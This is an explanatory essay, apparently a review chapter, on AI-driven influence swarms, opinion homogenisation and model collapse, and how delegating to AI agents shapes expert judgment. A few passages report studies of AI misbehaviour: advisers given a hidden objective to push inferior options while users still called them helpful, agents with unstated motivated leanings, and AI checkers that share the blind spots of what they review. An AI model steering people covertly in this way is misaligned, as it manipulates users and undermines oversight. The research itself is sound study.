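People who distrust strangers online may turn to famous or verified accounts. Article co-author Kevin Leyton-Brown expects this to help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to break through, according to SciTechDaily's *The AI Threat You’ll Never See Coming Is Already Talking to You* (2026). Professional journalism might also regain readers, which would be a benefit. But a parent with an unusual and correct objection to the ban may struggle to be heard without fame or access to a newspaper.

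### Defences and what they cost

Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover. They do not expect any defence to stop every swarm.

**Coordination detection** looks for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Fast Company's *How GenAI makes foreign influence campaigns on social media even worse*, by a researcher at Indiana University, lists signs such as synchronised posts and identical sets of links or images. The method doesn't require judging whether a post is true, and it doesn't depend on recognising AI-written text, which detectors could not reliably do for real social media accounts. But swarms that vary their timing and wording will leave fewer traces, and genuine campaigns are often coordinated too.

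Even a good detector would flag many real people as fake. Cyabra classified about 19,300 of 168,000 accounts as fake or coordinated. If that count were correct, a detector that caught 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the real accounts would flag about 7,400 real people, or 29 percent of all the accounts it flagged. Detection also requires monitoring all users continuously, and a record of who acts together would help a government find protest organisers. Schroeder and colleagues call for public audits and a process for handling false positives.

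**Proof of personhood** would let account holders show that they are human. If each person could get only one such proof, a single operator could no longer pose as forty parents. The simplest methods rely on identity documents or biometrics, which would exclude the millions of people online who have no identification and would endanger dissidents who need anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour cryptographic methods that verify a person without revealing a name. Operators could still hijack verified accounts or pay their owners. Proof of personhood also wouldn't show that the opinions an account posts are its owner's own. Some of the fake personas that Cyabra found had real people behind them, and the influencers who spread Russian material are real people too.

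**An independent observatory** would link universities, civil society groups and international bodies to pool evidence and publish verified reports. Much of the evidence now comes from companies with something at stake. OpenAI, for example, investigated a campaign against the data centres its business depends on. An observatory could also examine disputes like the one over TikTok's AI influencers. It would need access to data about ordinary users, which Schroeder and colleagues would restrict to narrow, privacy-preserving inputs and controlled research environments. Platforms might refuse to share even that, and governments could attack the observatory's findings or funding. Its reports might also arrive after the vote, or draw attention to an operation that had failed.

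**Limits on paid engagement** aim to make swarms less profitable. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that swarms promote, ignore fake likes when they rank posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. These limits would hurt commercial services like the one Anthropic found, and spammers who rely on advertising revenue. To enforce them, platforms would have to inspect payments and business relationships, including those of small creators who have done nothing wrong. A state that pays its own operators would lose little. And if platforms demote any post with fake likes, someone who opposes the phone ban could buy fake likes for posts by parents who support it to get those posts demoted.

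## How AI output fed back to people and models can narrow the range of ideas

A fake majority misleads people about what others think. Opinions can also become less varied without any deception, if many people get their ideas from similar AI systems and later systems learn the same ideas from those people.

Suppose a school board posts online a thousand similar letters about phone bans that parents wrote with AI help. An AI agent searching for parents' views finds the letters and reports that parents care about the three points they share. A company may also train its next model on the letters. When parents in another district ask an AI about phone bans, they get the same three points, which now seem to be the views of a thousand parents.

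Each of these steps is easy to imagine on a large scale. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 percent of US news articles. A system that searches the web before it answers can pick up such text without being retrained. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates models that retrieve their own earlier answers, points out that the text need not be written by AI. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write the article herself. The list would still come from the model, but no detector of AI writing would flag it. Journalists who all relied on Google's top results had a similar effect on one another, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

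The loop could also affect which subjects come up. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) draws on older research showing that the information people find most easily influences what they consider important. If assistants always mention distraction and cheating but never mention the pupils who use a phone to monitor their diabetes, few letters will mention those pupils either.

### A small model of the loop

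A simple calculation shows how strongly a shared source can narrow opinion. Treat each parent's view of phone bans as a number. In each round, a parent moves a fraction a of the way toward a common AI answer, c. Then something in her own life, such as a talk with a teacher, moves her by a random amount, e:

new view = (1 − a) × old view + a × c + e

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out the views are. The AI answer adds nothing to it, because everyone gets the same one. If the views have variance V and the random changes have variance s², the variance in the next round is (1 − a)²V + s². In the long run V stops changing, which gives:

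V = s² / (1 − (1 − a)²)

| Pull toward the AI answer (a) | Long-run variance when s² = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |

The views never become identical, because new variation keeps coming in. But doubling the pull from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly halves the variance. AI could also increase s² by giving people ideas they would not have had. If s² doubled along with the pull, the variance would be 5.6, slightly higher than before either change. Whether AI narrows opinion therefore depends on which of the two effects is larger.

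Differences between AI answers reduce the narrowing. Suppose the parents use different assistants, whose answers have a variance of 1. If a is 0.5 and each parent stays with one assistant, her view settles around its answer, and the long-run variance rises from 1.3 to 2.3. If each parent instead gets an answer from a random assistant every round, the variance rises only to 1.7, because the answers partly average out in her view.

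The model omits a lot. It treats a view as a single number, which can't represent an argument that nobody has thought of before. The parents don't talk to one another, and nobody reacts against the AI. The model also leaves out whether a view is true, and losing variety matters less if people are giving up a mistake. Without the AI's pull, views in the model would spread apart without limit, but schools, friends and newspapers already keep real opinions from doing that.

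The AI's answer in the model also never changes. If the AI used the parents' average view as its answer, views would be just as spread out around that average, but the average could drift away from the truth.

### When models learn from other models

Shumailov and colleagues (2023; published in *Nature* in 2024) coined the term "model collapse" for the damage that builds up when each model learns from the previous one's output. Rare content disappears first. If one text in a hundred contains a certain argument, a random sample of 100 texts will miss it 37 percent of the time, and a model that learns only from such a sample cannot pass the argument on. Later, the output can settle into a narrow range unlike the original text. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) reproduces one of their examples, in which a small model continued a passage about church towers. By the ninth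 generation, it was listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually add synthetic data to human data rather than replace human data with it. The difference is large even when simply estimating an average from n measurements. The first estimate has an error variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single measurement. If each later estimate uses only n values simulated from the previous one, it adds another σ²/n, so the tenth estimate has ten times the original error variance.

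If all the earlier data stay in the pool, the newest batch is a smaller part of it each time. It makes up half the pool in the second generation and a third in the third, and its effect on the error variance shrinks with the square of that share:

error variance = σ²/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved for linear regression that if each generation of models trains on all the earlier data as well as new model output, the test error stays below 1.65 times the original, however many generations follow. In their experiments with language models, keeping the old data also prevented model collapse.

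Their reply is a good reason to doubt that models will inevitably deteriorate, but it has little bearing on people. An archive of human writing from 2020 contains the arguments people were making about phones then, but no newer ones. Text that people write today may also include ideas they took from AI.

Using several different models may also help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small model. They trained each copy on its share, pooled the text the copies produced, shared it out again and repeated this ten times. After each round they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but four models did best on average over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly but improved.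 Replacing a tenth of the training text with original text each round also helped, but less than using a variety of models.

These models were thousands of times smaller than current commercial ones. When Hodel and West tried somewhat larger models, collapse became worse in groups of one or two, so larger size alone may not prevent it. A model that predicts Wikipedia text well also does not necessarily offer people a range of views.

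### How public knowledge could collapse

Peterson focuses more on how people are affected when AI summaries are easier to get than original sources. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of the information they think is available and worth having.

In his simulation, knowledge is a bell-shaped curve with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Each of 25 people can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for an AI draw from the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 draws make up public knowledge. People earn more if their draw brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, so neglected ideas become more valuable. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge is complete.

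Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical curves) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI draws cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. He reports that half-price draws left public knowledge 3.2 times further from the truth, but these gaps imply a factor of 4.4.

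The results depend heavily on how much the AI leaves out. In the main version, it excludes everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, or over 40 percent of the distribution. When it covers everything within two standard deviations, it does little harm. People also preserve more of the range if they quickly notice that rare ideas are valuable, and without new generations, the narrowing does not keep getting worse.

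Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied AI answers actually are. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Their measure of diversity is:

D = exp(−Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of claims in group i. A model that makes 100 different claims scores 100 if it makes them equally often, and much lower if it mostly repeats a few of them.

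Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in three of the four model families, which suggests that AI answers don't necessarily get narrower with each generation. But even the most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 for variety, compared with 3,110 for the first 40 Google results. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, and models scored higher when they could draw on web pages. For five of the eight countries tested, answers on country-specific topics matched English Wikipedia better than local-language Wikipedia.

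A false claim adds as much to the score as a true one, so a model could get a high score by making things up. The score also combines the answers to 200 requests, but a parent who asks one question sees only one answer.

### When accurate advice reduces shared knowledge

Shared knowledge could also shrink because people stop adding to it. In the economics working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. The school board member needs to know how phones affect attention and how pupils in her district get home. When she looks into her own district, she also learns something general, and a little of that reaches other boards. If an AI agent already has information about her district, she can make a better decision today without looking into it herself, but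 then other boards learn nothing from her.

In the model, general knowledge eventually falls to zero if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own efforts in response. Less accurate advice can therefore leave people better off in the long run, and Acemoglu and colleagues examine a policy of deliberately making the advice less accurate. Better ways to pool what people learn always help in the model. As evidence that AI can weaken shared knowledge, Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

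*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but objects that Acemoglu and colleagues never measured how much people cut back their own effort, which their main result depends on. It also considers deliberately vague AI mostly unworkable, because competitors would offer something better, and doubts that AI will remain unable to create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this last objection in an extension where AI generates some knowledge itself. General knowledge then stays above zero, but the danger remains as long as AI cannot fully replace human effort.

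People may be able to protect themselves by not accepting every AI answer. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues based on Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers depend on others to keep learning. The paradox remained when the simulation added an AI system that tracked the population's average, but disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer had failed. To do this, people must notice the failure, which is harder for a school board judging a phone ban than for a cook trying a recipe.

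### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model the whole feedback loop between people and AI. They define "lock-in" as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent, and they suspect that the loop could lock in false beliefs.

In one model, an AI system and its users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own imprecise measurements and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each user treats this report as new evidence, although it is partly based on what she told the AI earlier. She becomes more confident and tells the AI so, and its next report reflects her increased confidence.

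Let N be the number of users plus the AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the AI's. Each time beliefs travel from the users to the AI and back, their weight changes by a factor of:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the factor is above 1, recycled beliefs gain influence faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If it is 1 or less, the group finds the right answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for the group to go wrong.

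That low threshold depends on the assumption that the AI becomes more confident with every user it hears from. If it averaged its users' beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the factor would be λ₂, so the group would go wrong only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking could pull beliefs back toward the truth.

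The researchers next simulated 100 people and an AI authority, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people started with opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, consulted the authority over many rounds and updated their beliefs. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme. However, the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Language models also tend to follow a majority, so real people might well resist for longer.

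Qiu and colleagues looked for the same effect in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. If new versions of a model pass users' ideas back to them, the variety in what people write should start to fall faster after an update. On the main measure, which covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion, the trend turned downward at all three updates with enough data.

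The other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers say they do not know why the drops occurred. An update might change what people use a chatbot for, and people do not necessarily believe what they type into it.

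### Style, ideas and reasoning

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews the evidence on language, perspective and reasoning separately, because people can write alike and think differently, or reach the same conclusion for different reasons. The journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published it as an opinion article in March 2026, according to a University of Southern California news story by Grimmett.

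The most direct evidence is about style. Sourati and colleagues cite findings that writing has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific journals. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in recordings of academic talks and podcasts after its release. Some of the speakers may have been reading from AI-written scripts. Similar wording also doesn't imply similar opinions, since board members who all say "delve" may still disagree about phone bans as much as before.

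Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested ideas as well as style by having about 300 people write very short stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for a story idea. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained the most. Each writer had a good reason to use AI, even though the stories written with it resembled one another more.

Sourati and colleagues describe similar results in other tasks. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but the ideas were less diverse. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants who used AI suggestions to write about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols. Jakesch and colleagues found that a writing assistant designed to favor one view shifted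 users' own survey answers toward that view. This shows that AI can change opinions, but it doesn't show that ordinary assistants move everyone's opinions the same way.

Scientists also seem to study a narrower range of topics when they use AI. Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed about 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and attracted more citations, but research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6 percent smaller and led to 22 percent less engagement between scientists. Many of these papers used AI to analyse data, and some appeared long before chatbots. AI may therefore have narrowed research by drawing scientists toward problems with plenty of data, rather than by suggesting ideas to them. If so, more varied chatbot answers would do little to widen the range of topics.

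The evidence is weakest for reasoning. As an example of what could be lost, Sourati and colleagues cite research in which Native American children from the Menominee tribe often grouped animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children relied more on biological categories. Sourati and colleagues worry that people will come to see the step-by-step explanations that chatbots favour as the only correct way to reason. But most of the studies they cite examine how models reason, or how people perform a single task with AI. They acknowledge that researchers still need long-term studies of how people's reasoning changes.

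### Experiments in which AI added variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024) reported a very different result from Doshi and Hauser's. More than 800 people thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing ideas from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. Their ideas then became examples for later participants, creating a feedback loop. People who saw many AI ideas were no more creative individually, but their ideas as a group were more diverse, and diversity grew faster from one round to the next.

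In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku and colleagues (2025) had participants choose a story from their neighbours in a network, rewrite it and pass it on. Some networks consisted only of people, some only of AI agents, and some of both. The AI networks produced the most varied stories at first, but over time the mixed networks overtook them. The AI agents kept little of the original stories, while people kept more, so the mixed networks may have combined new material from the AI agents with the variety of the original stories.

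These findings don't necessarily contradict the others. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers working on the same task each got a starting point from the same model, which resembles a stronger pull toward a common answer. In the other two experiments, AI ideas were mixed with human ideas and gave people more to choose from, which resembles a larger s² in the variance model. People thinking of new uses for a brick also don't have to settle on one answer, as they do when deciding whether to ban phones.

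A parent who asks AI for the main arguments and puts them in her letter will probably write much the same letter as her neighbours. If she first writes down her own concerns and then asks what she has missed, the AI is more likely to add something. But if thousands of parents ask what they have missed, the AI may give them all the same argument.

### Whether varied models, prompts and personalisation help

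Choosing among several models helps only if their answers differ, and leading models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. Hodel and West's results suggest that companies competing on current performance have little reason to build specialised models, which did worse at first and showed an advantage only after several rounds. Users who each stay with a different model would preserve more variety than users who switch at random, according to the variance model, but they would be less likely to notice their own model's blind spots.

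Varying the prompts is easier but also has limits. Sourati and colleagues report that a model told to answer as a member of a particular group often gives the group's average view or a stereotype. Web search seems more promising, since it made the answers in Wright and colleagues' study considerably more varied. The benefit differed between countries and was larger where the search results were more varied. Wright and colleagues warn that it could disappear if AI-written pages come to dominate those results.

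Personalised chatbots could make people's ideas more alike even if they give each person a different answer, according to a Nautilus essay by the director of a centre on AI and society at Florida Atlantic University. The director suspects that chatbots lead users with similar personalities and chat histories to the same conclusions, while each user feels she has discovered something unique, and calls this "intellectual leveling". The evidence is chat transcripts that worried users sent in, many of them about whether chatbots are conscious. People who write to an AI ethicist are likely to have had similar conversations, so the transcripts can't show what happens to other users. A researcher could test the claim by giving chatbots many different user profiles, asking the same questions and checking whether similar profiles lead to similar answers more often than the profiles themselves would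 explain.

Qiu and colleagues raise a different objection, that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In the variance model, suppose the AI's answer is 60 percent the parent's own view and 40 percent the common answer. A pull of 0.5 then has the same effect as a pull of 0.2, and the long-run variance rises from 1.3 to 2.8. Opinions stay more varied, but only because the AI tells each parent more of what she already thinks.

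The *Nautilus* essay proposes that chatbots use what they know about a person to disagree with her constructively, by presenting the best opposing case. A parent who wants a strict ban would hear about the pupil with diabetes, and a parent who opposes any ban would hear about the pupil who can't concentrate. Each would learn something her own view had left out. But if every chatbot used the same best case for each side, the debate might end up with two standard arguments instead of one.

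## How delegation to AI agents can displace human reasoning

Someone who delegates a task to an AI agent hands over more of the reasoning than someone who asks a chatbot for feedback, because the agent also chooses which evidence to gather and how to analyse it. A parent writing a letter who asks a chatbot what she has missed, for example, still writes the letter herself. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that researchers examined about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks.

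Delegation could displace people's reasoning in three ways. People may adopt an agent's framing of a question without noticing, lose skills they no longer practise, and receive more work from agents than they can check. Researchers have tested the first two in experiments, while the evidence on the third comes mostly from workplaces and surveys.

### Who makes the judgment calls

Suppose a school board asks its research officer whether phone bans have raised achievement in the district. She must decide whether to measure exam marks or attendance, and whether to count every school or only those that enforced the ban. Each option may be defensible, and her choices can determine the result.

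In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts still make such choices themselves when an agent does the analysis. Anthropic, their employer, summarised the results in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate a subsidised advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. All had experience in causal inference, which means working out from data what causes what. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent.

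The analysts made four decisions and then a recommendation. For each one, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had to make the best case for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to drop the option if the evidence went against it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel gives the rate of agreement for each decision.

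| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count each farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels after adjustment, or compare changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only enrolled farms | 81% |

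Analysts matched the agent 86 percent of the time on average, compared with about half the time if they had ignored it. They would match it 86 percent of the time if they followed it on 72 percent of decisions and made up their own minds on the rest, since 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86.

Some analysts had stated a preference before an AI agent argued for an option. They switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 percent when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

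Afterwards, 52 percent of those who answered a questionnaire rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most analysts accurately recalled what they had decided, but when they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments at least once, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Not mentioning the agent is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because people justifying a method to a client normally give the reasons without saying who suggested them. But Obozrevatel reports that the agent had about as much influence on people who called the recommendation their own as on people who acknowledged the agent's leading role. As Turner concludes, asking people how much they relied on AI does not reveal its full influence.

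### How technical choices reach the recommendation

The agent's open advice on the final recommendation had less effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54 percent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured ending it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this difference was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069) but was significant without adjustment for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.037). By that stage the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with.

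But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the agent's leanings on those four decisions alone, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common recommendation. A prediction fitted to so few people may be less accurate for new ones. Still, the result suggests that an agent can affect what a board decides through choices that look purely technical, even if its direct advice has little effect.

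TecnoAndroid objects that people can follow a persuasive and methodologically sound argument without giving up their intellectual autonomy. Every option was defensible, so nobody was led into an error, and an analyst without a firm view may lose little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. But the agent would have argued for the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way, and most analysts would apparently have accepted that too. After hearing a good case for one option, they seldom worked out the case for the other.

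The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. Herdağdelen and colleagues strengthened the agent's leanings so that they could measure them, and they tested only one task with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. They also didn't test whether a human colleague making the same arguments would have influenced analysts just as much.

Delegation may also have improved the calculations. Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of 11 who worked without AI, and the agent's users finished in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. But those 11 chose to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the gap.

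### Why expertise and satisfaction are poor safeguards

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that analysts' experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. A study of fifty people is too small to rule out that experience offers some protection, but older studies give little reason to expect much. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents with seven to nine years of experience relied on manipulated listing prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their own judgment.

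Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Unlike the honest agent in the analyst experiment, some of these advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. They raised the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly five to eight times, yet at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. A company that judges its agents by user satisfaction could therefore miss this kind of bad advice.

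AI suggestions may also stop people from recognising that they don't know something. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro asked difficult questions and always allowed the answer "I don't know", according to TecnoAndroid. People gave that answer much less often when they saw AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. The rise in confidence is the more worrying result, since wrong suggestions were bound to reduce accuracy. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

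### One agent's leaning in many teams

The analyst experiment paired each person with one agent, so it did not test the pressure that several agreeing agents can exert. Each agent's leanings were also drawn at random, so the agents pushed different analysts in different directions. If many teams used the same model and it always favoured the same option, the leanings would no longer cancel out.

Suppose that research teams left to themselves would split evenly on each of the four decisions. Two teams would then make the same four choices one time in 16. If each team instead follows a shared leaning 86 percent of the time, the chance that two teams agree on one decision rises to 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76, and the chance that they agree on all four rises to 0.76⁴, or about one in three. A school board that read their reports might take the similar results for independent confirmation. The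 researchers who ran the experiment warn of such a "false consensus", according to IT之家. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes their concern that arbitrary AI preferences could shape policy although nobody chose them.

The harm depends on whether agents share such leanings, and the evidence on this conflicts. *AI "Errors"* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI models repeated an analysis that 164 human teams had already done. The models used a narrow set of methods, so their estimates varied much less than the human teams' did. On complex tasks, their estimates also differed systematically from the human ones, mainly because of the statistical model they chose.

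*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent Codex varied its methods as much as human teams did, and that Claude Code varied them considerably more. Both reached conclusions broadly consistent with the human ones. When given the same prior belief, Claude Code mainly changed which countries it included, while Codex changed its statistical methods. An audit of one agent may therefore be little help in predicting how another will behave, and the danger of a false consensus will vary with the task and the agent.

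AI agents can also have leanings that no researcher planted. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents received identical numbers presented as evidence on different subjects. Their analyses changed with the subject, most clearly in a medical task and less so in tasks about elections and geopolitics. Agents rarely state the beliefs behind their analytic choices when they record their work, so a person who reads the record may not notice those beliefs.

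### What happens to skills that people stop using

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to a tool. Most offloading is harmless, and few people regret no longer doing long division. It becomes a problem if people lose a skill they still need, such as noticing an agent's mistakes.

The best evidence comes from experiments that give some people AI help and then test everyone without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, some of whom had an AI assistant for tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. These participants did better while they had the assistant, but once they lost it they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. About ten minutes of help was enough to produce the effect. That is too short a time to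 forget arithmetic, so the participants probably lost willingness to struggle with a problem more than they lost skill. The harm is small if people regain that willingness after an hour of unaided work, but people who have an assistant for every task may never work unaided for that long.

Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey over several mathematics sessions. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

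Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check AI-written code. Developers who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to score well, but they had chosen to use it that way and may already have been keener to learn.

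These experiments tested people who were still learning or practising a task. Evidence that established experts lose skills is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the tool was introduced and 22.4 percent after. The doctors may have come to rely on the tool, but the study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could also explain some of the fall.

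Surveys provide even less evidence about causes. Gerlich (2025) found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on measures of critical thinking in a sample of 666 people. AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Anthropic surveyed and interviewed its own staff. Some of the 132 engineers and scientists surveyed feared losing the deeper skills of writing and checking code, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Their fear doesn't show that they have lost skills, but they work with agents every day and know what the job requires.

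A profession can also lose a skill if fewer beginners learn it, even if its current members don't forget it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. According to Inc. Russia, that share fell from 27 to 9 percent. Anthropic is an unusual company, and beginners may find work elsewhere. But if other employers did the same, there might be too few experienced people in ten years to check the agents' work.

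### More output than people can check

People can have the skill to review AI agents' work but lack the time. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced.

If a person had six hours of agent work to check for each hour of her own, she could spend at most ten minutes on each agent hour, even if she did nothing else. Agent hours are a rough measure of work, because agents spent 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond, according to Inc. Russia. A company that wants more from its agents will be tempted to shorten or remove the human step they wait for.

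Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and this kind of supervision rose from 10 to 22 percent of interactive sessions. Monitoring can be a sensible use of attention, since people don't have to read every line to catch important mistakes, but the tools only show what their designers thought to look for.

Reliable agents may also lead people to check less. A scientific director at Drexel University's centre for applied AI, cited by Inc. Russia, argues that when a system works well for months, employees learn that checking rarely changes the result. They stop looking closely, but their employer still expects them to step in when the system fails. Checking less is a reasonable response to an employee's own experience.

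Peer review shows what may happen when AI both adds to the work to be judged and does some of the judging. *Peer review in the age of machines* cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, over half of whom had used AI tools when reviewing manuscripts. Using AI to find missing references leaves the reviewer's judgment intact, but using it to write the report may not. In an Anthropic survey, social scientists were more optimistic about AI helping to write publishable papers than about its effect on the social sciences as a whole. This would make sense if each researcher gains from writing more papers while everyone shares the burden of reviewing them.

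AI-assisted reviews can also change which papers get published. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona et al., 2024) estimated that reviewers for a large machine-learning conference used AI to help write at least 15.8 percent of their reviews. Those reviews tended to give higher scores, and papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they had an AI-assisted review. The comparison relied on AI-text detection software and on matching similar papers, so it is less certain than an experiment would be.

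### When agents check one another

When AI agents produce too much output for people to review, an obvious solution is to have other agents check it and summarize it for them. This works well if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in ten of every 100 reports, and each checker catches 80 percent of those mistakes. If the checkers' misses are unrelated, one checker leaves two faulty reports in every 100, and three checkers leave fewer than one in every 1,000.

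Now suppose that half of the mistakes are of a kind that every checker also makes and misses. One checker then leaves six faulty reports and three leave about five, because the extra checkers only catch mistakes from the other half. This is a realistic worry, because Goel and colleagues found that AI judges tend to favour models with mistakes like their own.

A summary also leaves out the choices that shaped the result. The research officer might read that phone bans raised achievement by 4 percent and that two agents confirmed the calculation. She would not learn that measuring attendance would have given a different answer, because all the agents used exam marks without questioning that choice. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* reports that a single change to an agent's instructions could dramatically alter its verdict while barely changing its numerical estimates. The verdict is therefore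 more easily influenced than the estimates, and someone who reads only the verdict can't notice when the two don't match.

People who check agents in this way judge whether the checking process is trustworthy rather than whether a claim is true. That can be reasonable if some people outside the process still test the results directly, but it is fragile if the only evidence that the checkers work comes from the checkers themselves.

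### Google DeepMind's account and its sanctuaries

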